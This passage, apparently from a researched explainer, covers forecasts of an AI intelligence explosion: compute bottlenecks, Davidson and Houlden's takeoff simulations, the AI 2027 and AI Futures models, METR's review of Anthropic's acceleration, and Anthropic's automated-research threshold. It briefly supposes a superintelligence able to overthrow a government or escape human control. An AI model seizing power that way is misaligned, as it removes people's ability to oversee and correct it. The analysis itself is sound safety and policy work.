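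This reasoning works only if Anthropic's experiment compute stayed on its old path. If Tadepalli is right that the company greatly increased it, the extreme view could still be true. The evidence also doesn't test more moderate views, which Davidson finds more plausible, on which compute would limit progress only at several times the present pace. In the first version of his essay, dated 12 November, Davidson wrote more confidently that the doubling ruled out strong bottleneck views held by some economists. By 18 November he had weakened this claim and raised his confidence in the second link only slightly.

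METR's evidence also doesn't show what would happen if training compute stopped growing. Some algorithms may work well only at ever larger scales, and Anthropic's scale was still increasing. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, a finding Lorica (2026) also emphasises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But METR wasn't confident about this, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several bottlenecks.

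The third link runs from more research effort back to more capable AI. METR thought that factors other than AI had contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Davidson infers that a given amount of effort brings somewhat more progress than he had thought, which makes this link a bit stronger. He adds that people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should raise their estimate of this link instead, unless hiring or experiment compute also sped up a lot, because something must explain the faster progress. That exception matters because one of METR's interviewees credited hiring and Tadepalli credits experiment compute.

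Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop can sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch index raises research effort by about 15%, which offers a rough way to gauge the combined strength of the first two links. A labour uplift of 10x, spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, comes to just over 15% per point. But if labour makes up only half of research effort, the same uplift raises total effort about 3.2-fold, or 7.5% per point, about half the threshold. Anthropic's best internal model in October probably scored higher than Opus 4.8, which would lower both per-point figures, though the average may again hide a recent rise.

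Davidson concludes that the evidence makes an explosion more likely but that "it could still go either way". Even if the loop is too weak to keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make AI progress much faster than it is now.

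## How do forecasters estimate its timing, speed and size?

Most forecasters combine an estimate of how far AI still has to go with an estimate of how fast it will progress. Their models differ mainly in whether they measure the distance in computation, years of past progress, or the years human researchers would need to cover it. Every model relies partly on judgement, since nobody has observed full automation or what follows it. One or two inputs usually determine most of the answer.

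### A gap measured in computation

In 2023 Tom Davidson built a model for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He measured this gap in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. His best guess was that a system able to do all the tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20% of them, but he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

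He then estimated how quickly developers would cross this gap. In a simple calculation that assumed no help from AI in the research, effective compute grew about threefold a year, so the crossing took eight years. Modelling human investment more carefully lengthened this to 12 years, and letting AI automate part of the research shortened it to five. Finally, he ran a Monte Carlo simulation, running the model many times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges he thought plausible. The median crossing time was about three years. It was less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

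In this model, the size of the gap mostly determines how long it takes to cross. In the five-year run, effective compute grew on average a little over sixfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gap would take 15 months to cross, and a gap of 100 million would take ten years. Davidson based his range on evidence from biology and machine learning, which he said was only a weak guide. His personal forecast had the same three-year median as the simulation but a wider spread, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

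The model's median date for AGI was 2043. Davidson also guessed that superintelligence would follow within a year, because AGI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold. He wrote little about this last step in 2023, but it became the main subject of his later work.

### Simulating what happens after full automation

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden begin at the moment when AI takes over all AI research. They assume that 30 AI systems that are as capable as a human researcher and think 30 times as fast replace each one, so research labour rises 900-fold while the stock of chips stays fixed. Their simulation draws four inputs at random and uses a version of the standard model in which progress depends on both labour and compute for experiments.

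| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2x | 8x | 32x |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Number of times the pace doubles when parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden estimated the initial speed-up in several ways. When five researchers were asked directly how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress, their answers implied about 10x for software. When the same researchers considered each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied 28x. A simple economic formula gives 15x. In that formula, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace of progress by only 2.8, because they duplicate work and share the same chips. Making each of them 30 times faster multiplies it by another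 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8x, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easier improvements.

For r, they started with Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision and adjusted it five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from computer vision | – | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper | × 2 | 2.8 |
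| Developers also improve models after their main training | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for easy gains at ever larger hardware scales | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation arrives | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The final value depends heavily on each step. Without the doubling for greater capability, it would be about 0.6, and progress would slow after full automation. Without the correction for hardware scale, it would be about 2.1, and progress would accelerate strongly.

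The most speculative input is how much software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10^28 calculations, compared with the roughly 10^24 a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. Software would then have to become about 10,000 times as efficient to match human learning. They list seven ways to do better than the brain, such as giving the system far more data for its size (10 to 100,000 times), choosing better study material (3 to 300 times) and escaping the brain's physical constraints (3 to 100 times). Multiplied together, the seven guesses give an improvement of 10^4 to 10^14 times. They lowered the top of this range to 10^10 in case they had counted some gains twice.

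In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, and progress slows from then on.

In 57% of the runs, AI made at least three years' worth of progress within one year, and in 18% it made at least ten years' worth. For the same progress within four months, the figures were 41% and 12%. Davidson and Houlden round the one-year figures to about 60% and 20%. They count software and hardware progress together and assume that each has recently supplied half, so three years' worth of overall progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements.

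Three years of AI progress roughly separate GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT, and ChatGPT from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. That much progress corresponds to about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. Six years' worth would be a millionfold increase, which Ryan Greenblatt estimates might let a company run 1,000 times as many copies, each considerably more capable and thinking four times as fast. By that estimate, a workforce of 30,000 AI systems, each as capable as a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person, would become 30 million AI researchers, each well beyond any human and thinking 120 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden think 30 years' worth of progress in one year would require a fundamentally new approach to AI, since even their most distant limit allows only 16 years' worth.

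### How much of the result is guesswork?

A common objection to models like this is that their equations make guesses look like measurements. Davidson and Houlden largely agree. They call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation", warn of "garbage in, garbage out" and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

The simulation's headline probabilities closely follow Davidson and Houlden's guess about the initial speed-up. If there were no feedback loop and software progress continued at its initial speed-up for a year, three years' worth of overall progress in that year would require a speed-up of 6x, and ten years' worth would require 20x. The range they assumed for the initial speed-up gives a 60% chance of exceeding 6x and a 17% chance of exceeding 20x, almost the same as the simulation's 57% and 18%. The feedback loop makes a large difference to individual runs, but it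 speeds some up and slows others down, so the effects nearly cancel.

The simulation also leaves out uncertainty about its equations, because every run sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute to exactly 1. If it were 0.5, as in the earlier example, even 900 times as much labour could at most double research output, and a doubling is the bottom of the assumed range. Readers who think compute bottlenecks are a serious constraint therefore have reason to put both probabilities lower.

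In another version of the model, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before it automates it completely. The chance of three years' worth of progress in one year barely changes, at 59%, but the chance of ten years' worth nearly doubles, to 32%. Davidson and Houlden attribute the rise to more favourable assumptions about r and the limits of software, and say their overall conclusion still holds. The gradual version looks more realistic after METR's finding that Anthropic had probably doubled its pace with people still directing the research.

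Forecasters would have to guess even without the equations, and the model makes their guesses easy to adjust. Someone who thinks 8x is too high can enter 3x and see how the result changes. The model is more useful for showing what the result depends on than for predicting it.

### Milestones and human-only years

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the method behind the later part of the scenario. They chose four milestones and estimated how long people would take to get from each to the next without AI's help or more hardware. They then estimated how much faster AI would make software research at each milestone, and used these estimates to simulate how long it would take to reach the last one.

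| Milestone | Speed-up of software research | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the best human coder, but faster and cheaper | 5x | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher: matches the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaper | 25x | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human AI researcher | 250x | 95 years | November 2027 |
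| Artificial superintelligence: much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000x | – | April 2028 |

In the first step, for example, four years of human work would take almost ten months at a constant speed-up of 5x. But AI keeps improving during this step, so the speed-up rises towards 25x and the median time falls to about four months. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times as fast, but it speeds up research only 5x because researchers still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results.

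The forecast depends mostly on the estimates of human-only time and the speed-ups. The central estimates of human-only time add up to 118 years, which AI is forecast to cover in 13 months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the last gap runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and their interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The median of April 2028 is therefore much less precise than it looks.

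It can also be hard to tell what the milestones include. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* takes its title from the principle that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. Its author later agreed that the objection came mainly from misunderstanding the milestones, and suggested that the forecasts list the activities each one covers.

All of these dates assume a superhuman coder in March 2027. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimated that date separately, partly by extending METR's trend in time horizons. The scenario team considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, though they later raised the figure to about 75%.

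### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced its earlier models with a single one, the AI Futures Model. It first estimates when AI will become an "automated coder", meaning that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To do this, it extends METR's time-horizon trend and adjusts for changes in compute, staff and help from AI.

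The next stage depends on "research taste", or skill in choosing experiments and learning from them. Once AI matches the best human researchers at this too, it becomes a superhuman AI researcher and can fully automate AI research. Progress after that depends on whether AI's research taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Davidson and Houlden ask much the same question, but they measure better software by the number of researchers it is equivalent to. The AI Futures Project considers research taste a more natural measure, and its model also lets compute grow.

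With Eli Lifland's central settings, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. Most of the change came from correcting the model rather than from new evidence about AI. The forecasters attributed about two of the five years to a lower estimate of how much early AI would help with research, because the old model had not properly allowed for diminishing returns and contained a bug that exaggerated this help. Revised parameters, slower expected growth in compute and staff, and the inclusion of compute for experiments each added about another year.

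An explosion was also less likely in the new model. In the median case, if research taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. The doublings got faster in 38% of runs. After adjusting for what the model left out, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the automated coder, and a 60% chance within three years.

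Forecast dates moved earlier again during 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. He had also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the time horizon doubles steadily every four months, lowering that requirement brings the date forward by about six months on its own.

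By August the group was looking for an alternative to time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added one method based on revenue and another based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. They preferred the second, which extrapolates the growth of the speed-up minus one, because a speed-up of 1x means that AI gives no help. A rise from 1.5x to 2x therefore doubles the gain, as does a rise from 2x to 3x.

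### The update of November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic changed the group's forecasts much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, based on the doubled pace and AI's estimated 80% share of the acceleration. They put this five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November.

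They responded with several new forecasts of when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. They now define its arrival as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI.

| Method | What it assumes | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027, depending on the treatment of uncertainty |
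| Labour uplift | The speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks at each level of automation continue their trend | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps adding a larger proportional speed-up than the last | December 2027 if staff reports are accurate; July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago |
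| Davidson's toy model | A software intelligence explosion takes place | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Only runs in which AI's effect reaches 1.7x in November 2026 count | February 2027 |

Most of the simpler methods leave out the further speed-up from AI automating more of the research, and including it would make the forecast dates earlier. But the labour method relies on staff reports, which may be too high. All the forecasters concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

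The methods agree fairly well, but they are far from independent. Several use data from Anthropic alone, and METR's estimate influenced the overall forecasts most. If the pace were only 1.3x, the low end of what METR considered plausible, the same 80% share would put AI's contribution at a little over 1.2x, and there would be much less reason to revise the dates.

The earliest date, February 2027, is probably the weakest. To get it, Lifland and colleagues discarded every run of the model that didn't match their 1.7x figure. This is a sensible correction if the original settings were merely too cautious, but if the model's structure is wrong or METR's estimate is too high, the surviving runs may match the figure for the wrong reasons. The date moves later if the runs must also match a 1.2x effect in May 2026. The forecasters tried to explain the model's failure but couldn't reach a strong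 conclusion.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the direction of the change but not its full size. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility. He also thinks they should have revised their forecasts months earlier, because METR mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. If he is right, part of the sudden change in November reflects how much forecasters trusted the companies rather than how much AI had changed since August.

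### What AI researchers expect

Interviews give a different kind of evidence because they record why researchers expect or doubt an intelligence explosion. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate research, how companies would use such systems, and the risks and possible regulations.

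Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI gets very good at coding, then handles parts of research projects, and finally runs whole projects. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews. They mentioned compute as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

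Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong and that their leaders encouraged them to discuss the subject. Some academics said colleagues might treat them as cranks for raising it. Others pointed out that companies have a financial reason to exaggerate, and that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join them. All these explanations could be true, so the divide doesn't show which group is the better judge.

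Twenty participants gave a clear view on whether companies would release AI capable of greatly accelerating AI research. Half expected companies to keep it for internal use, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government. Those who expected internal use mostly cited competitive advantage and the shortage of compute, while those who expected release cited the need for revenue. Participants were also split on "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers. One forecaster argued that the more precisely anyone defines such a threshold, the less it captures the danger people worry about. Several sceptics preferred rules requiring companies to report their progress.

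The study can't establish how common any of these views is. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through personal contacts, so people who took the subject seriously were probably more likely to take part. One researcher developed the categories alone, and an AI system sorted some of the answers into them. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. One participant suggested a time horizon of 40 hours as a milestone. The leading systems managed an hour or two at the time, and Claude Mythos Preview has since reached at least 16 hours.

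### Which forecasts answer the same question?

By November 2026 several well-known researchers had given numerical estimates for an explosion, and these differed less than they seemed to. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, gave roughly a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. Patel described this superintelligence as powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano described it as AI much better than people at almost everything, which humans would have very little chance of competing with or controlling.

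Eleven days later, Patel (2026) published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel asked how likely it was that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. He reports Erdil's probability as about 20% and Kokotajlo's as more than 50%. In the conversation itself, Erdil gave 10% to 20% over the next three years, a period that runs to late 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040.

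| Forecaster | Event | Deadline or period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI goes from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | – | Median of 3 years |
| Davidson and Houlden | At least three years' worth of progress in one year | After full automation of AI research, with no new chips | About 60% |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | More likely than not |
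| AI Futures Project | AI able to automate all white-collar work | Before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown | 35–65% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | By November 2027, without a slowdown | About 1 in 3 |
| Kokotajlo | Explosion leading to AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | More than 50% |
| Erdil | Explosion leading to AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | About 20% |
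| Erdil | Full automation | – | Median of 2040 |

Only Kokotajlo's and Erdil's figures for the period before 2029 are estimates of the same thing. Davidson's three years is a length of time, not a date. Davidson and Houlden's 60% applies only once AI has fully automated AI research, so it can't be compared directly with a forecast for a particular year. Someone who accepted the 60% but thought full automation had only a 30% chance of arriving in time would put the chance of such an explosion at 18%, close to Erdil's figure.

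Erdil says he differs from Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly in how confident he is that AI can keep accelerating its own progress with a fixed stock of chips and little new data from outside. He doesn't think the evidence justifies high confidence in this. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research in 2027 is slightly more likely than not, and that progress will probably accelerate a great deal afterwards. He also expects the faster progress to remove present weaknesses, such as AI needing far more data than people do to learn something.

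Erdil's 20% chance before 2029 is consistent with his median of 2040, since that median puts half of his probability before 2040. Christiano's one in three could also be consistent with a probability near the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, because he is forecasting superintelligence, a more demanding milestone than AI that can automate white-collar work, and his deadline is several weeks earlier.

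Some of these disagreements will become easier to judge by the end of 2027. Patel reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online games shop Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. If AI companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027, that will count against Kokotajlo's central forecast, but only slightly against Christiano's, because he sees a two-in-three chance that superintelligence won't have arrived by then.

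## Could we see it coming?

Foreseeing a maximum-acceleration phase could mean predicting it years ahead, detecting its start, or predicting its course once it is under way. One of these may be possible when another isn't. Seismologists, for example, can detect an earthquake within seconds but can't predict the year one will hit a city. Forecasters have a poor record of predicting dates in AI. Detecting the start looks more feasible, at least for people inside AI companies, though even they have been late to notice an acceleration. Nobody has yet been able to test a long forecast of the phase's course.

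### Predicting it years ahead

The main reason for optimism about long-range prediction is that people have understood the mechanism for decades, and some have used it to make fairly specific forecasts. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described companies automating their own research over the next few years. When Lifland and colleagues compared that scenario with METR's estimate for Anthropic, they found AI's effect on the pace of progress five months ahead of schedule, which is a small error for a forecast of something that had never happened.

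But the same group's later, more elaborate model did worse on this measure. In August 2026, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Less than three months after that forecast, METR's report implied a speed-up of that size.

One miss doesn't prove that the model was bad. Events that a good forecaster gives a 4% chance should still happen about one time in 25. METR also wouldn't have been surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were only 1.3x, in which case the model didn't miss. Other well-informed people erred in the same direction, which is more worrying.

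Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of at most 1.3 times in 2026, which was too low if METR's central estimate is right. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing something close to what METR found, but they were reporting on their own work, not predicting it years ahead.

Making the usual forecast faster would have helped in these cases, but not with what *AI 2027* forecast for 2025, when progress ran at only about 65% to 75% of the scenario's pace. The same group then underestimated progress in the following year, so no single correction would have fixed both forecasts.

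Some forecasters avoid the question of acceleration by extrapolating what AI can do. Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations of recent trends in which, by mid-2028, AI completes AI research projects that take people months. This seems a reasonable way to estimate when the loop could become strong, but how the pace of progress changes afterwards depends on the returns to research effort.

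### How feedback magnifies small errors

A fully automated loop speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Forecasters' estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and a small error near that value can reverse the forecast. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months, researchers never duplicate one another's work (so λ is 1), and r is either 0.9 or 1.1.

| | r = 0.9 | r = 1.1 |
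|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
| Second doubling | 3.2 months | 2.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 4.1 months | 2.3 months |
| Tenth doubling | 6.0 months | 1.7 months |
| Time for all ten | 43 months | 23 months |

The second doublings differ by less than two weeks, a difference nobody could measure reliably with present methods. By the tenth, one loop is running about three and a half times as fast as the other. Davidson and Houlden's range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, is far wider than the gap between these two cases. Better data would narrow the range, but the range would have to shrink a great deal before anyone could say in advance whether r was above or below the threshold.

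The loops that are hardest to predict are those with r close to 1, but they change speed gradually, which makes the problem less severe. After three doublings, the two loops in the example are only about five weeks apart, and observers would have a year or two to work out which one they were in. If r were 3, they would learn much sooner that progress was accelerating, but they might have only weeks to respond.

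Even if everyone agrees that progress will accelerate, the dates remain uncertain. Mowshowitz points out that small changes in the rate of acceleration can dramatically change when things happen. He concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it works only when the crucial events happen in 2027.

### Does gradual progress give a warning?

Paul Christiano's argument for smooth progress implies that nobody should need to predict the phase years ahead, because slightly worse systems will do much of AI research before AI can do all of it, and people will be able to see the effects. The recent record partly supports him. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development work at Anthropic that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The change was clear while people still did the rest of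 the work themselves or supervised it more closely.

Some of the warning was public, too. Writing on 9 November, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had published an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5x about six weeks earlier, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes that model's abilities and risks. He was surprised that METR's report surprised so many people.

But people can see a warning and still have good reasons to doubt it. An earlier discussion on the page of LessWrong user wunan was about a system card in which Anthropic reported that all its tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. The company's heaviest AI users reported a median speed-up of 2x and an average above 3x. If accurate, these figures would have meant that even the most aggressive scenarios had underestimated progress. Participants suspected that the figures were inflated, and one cited METR's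 experiment in which developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

Their doubts were reasonable given what they knew. A false alarm would probably have looked much the same from outside, and anyone who raised the alarm at every high self-report would soon lose credibility. Gradual progress gives people evidence before the largest changes arrive, but they still have to judge which evidence to believe. Progress may also come in several steps and still be fast. Anthropic's rise from 1% to 26% took five months, and few legislatures could pass a law in that time.

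### Detecting the start

Mowshowitz observes that recursive self-improvement has no exact starting moment. Detecting the start of a maximum-acceleration phase takes time, because someone has to notice that a trend has become steeper and rule out a temporary jump.

Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch index give a rough idea of how long faster progress would have to last before it was noticeable. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) uses a recent trend of 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old rate, the old rate was about 15 points a year, and six weeks of faster progress would put a model only about 1.6 points above the old trend. Two unreleased models in METR's data each share a date with a public model but differ from it by 1.6 to 1.7 points. dprkay takes each pair to be versions of the same underlying model. If that is right, progress would have to stay doubled for several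 months before the change clearly exceeded the ordinary differences between versions.

Even then, more than one history can fit the scores. dprkay accepts that METR's data rule out a single jump followed by a return to the old rate. But a large jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits the scores quite well. The difference matters for forecasts because the jump may not happen again.

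Tests can also stop distinguishing between models just when progress gets faster. Suppose each new model quadruples the previous model's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). If the first model scores 50% on a test, the next three will score 80%, 94% and 98%. The gains shrink from 30 points to 14 to 4, so progress seems to be slowing although the models are improving steadily. The scores could flatten out even if each improvement were larger than the last.

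METR ran into a version of this problem with its time-horizon tests. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in its suite would take a person 16 hours or longer, too few to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Indexes that combine many benchmarks help by giving more weight to tests that still separate the models, but somebody has to keep producing harder tests. Timing a skilled person on a month-long task takes a month. Kinniment and colleagues published a new suite in November 2026 and still warned that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

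Companies can also look for changes in how research is done. These signs appear before the models are finished, but each is only loosely connected to the pace of progress.

| Indicator | When it would change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research done by AI | Early | AI may take over many easy tasks without adding much speed |
| Researchers' reports of their own speed | Early | People misjudge how much AI helps them |
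| Amount of code produced | Early | Extra code may not lead to better models |
| Gains in algorithmic efficiency | While new methods are being tested | Companies treat the figures as trade secrets |
| Scores on a capability index | Once a new model is ready to test | Scores are noisy and tests saturate |
| Revenue | After customers adopt the model | It also depends on prices, competition and available chips |

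Early indicators have misled people before. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse and poorly worded, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, and asked the company for more leading indicators. Code has a different weakness as an indicator. One commenter on Kwa's estimate of labour uplift wrote that AI lets their team test more product ideas, but that the team finds good ones about as often as before.

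No single indicator is likely to be both early and reliable. But if algorithmic efficiency, index scores and AI's share of research all started rising faster within the same few months, it would be hard to attribute all three to measurement error. Someone who can see all three could probably detect a large acceleration within months, but few people outside the AI companies can see them.

### Anthropic's warning threshold

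Anthropic has tried to define a dangerous acceleration in advance. Its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company can reach this threshold in two ways. It could build a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it could "observe or expect" that the pace of progress has doubled, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have before.

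The second route also requires Anthropic to compare the pace with both what it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. It must be plausible that AI's work, rather than more staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough, because the pace of progress would less than double.

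During the second half of 2026, Anthropic's public position went from "not yet" to "met" in less than three months.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's public risk report puts the acceleration at less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | Anthropic's first stock-market filing warns that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | An amended filing adds that this has already happened in the past, and that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
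| 5 November | METR publishes its review and considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 9 November | Anthropic states that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, doesn't meet the threshold, but calls this uncertain |
| 10 November | A second amendment states that Anthropic has met the threshold, because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress |

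In August, readers had little reason to suspect that the company was so close. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but that the company didn't yet believe it was moving twice as fast. ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted some of the uncertainty. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but less confidently than before, and its best tests based on research tasks had saturated.

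The private version of the report was much less definite. Brinsa writes that its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

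Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's estimate for October ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. The public wording was accurate about Anthropic's central estimate, but it made a result that was too close to call sound fairly reassuring. Any threshold set at a single number makes this likely, because the company has to report which side it is on even when the evidence is inconclusive.

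Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July remains in dispute. In its review, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered an earlier crossing plausible. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company hadn't crossed it by July. Cotra, writing the day after METR's report, thought it had done so by November.

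The answer depends partly on the baseline. METR's baseline included Anthropic's slow period before late 2025, whereas the policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress. Anthropic could therefore be improving its models at twice its past average rate and still not meet the policy's definition on observed progress alone.

Anthropic avoided this problem in November by relying on what it expected. There is good reason to allow this, because benchmark scores reflect research that has already happened, and a company that waited for them to prove a doubling would act only after a good deal of extra progress. But a decision based on forecasts is harder for outsiders to check. The filing doesn't state which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The evidence that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing included forecasts of metrics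 for future models. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

### What outsiders can see

The history of the threshold suggests that outsiders can learn of an acceleration, but late and mostly through people with special access. Almost four months passed between 15 July, when METR thinks Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold, and 10 November, when the company announced that it had. In that time, the field would make about eight months' worth of progress at twice the old pace, and more than three years' worth at ten times the old pace. If Anthropic crossed the threshold later than July, the delay was shorter, but a delay of any given length would still cover more progress as the pace increased.

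One reason for the delay is that companies use their best systems internally before releasing them. A new model can help build its successor for weeks or months before the public knows it exists, and some models are never released. METR needed scores from unreleased models to rule out a single jump in capability, and it had them only because Anthropic supplied them.

Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without anyone outside noticing. They propose that policymakers consider requiring companies to report standard indicators to governments and independent auditors. To detect the start of an explosion, they would track the fraction of research contributions made by AI and the pace of improvements such as algorithmic efficiency. To judge in advance how likely an explosion is, they would also ask how companies divide research spending among staff, compute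 for experiments and compute for AI that does research. Economists need that breakdown to estimate r more accurately.

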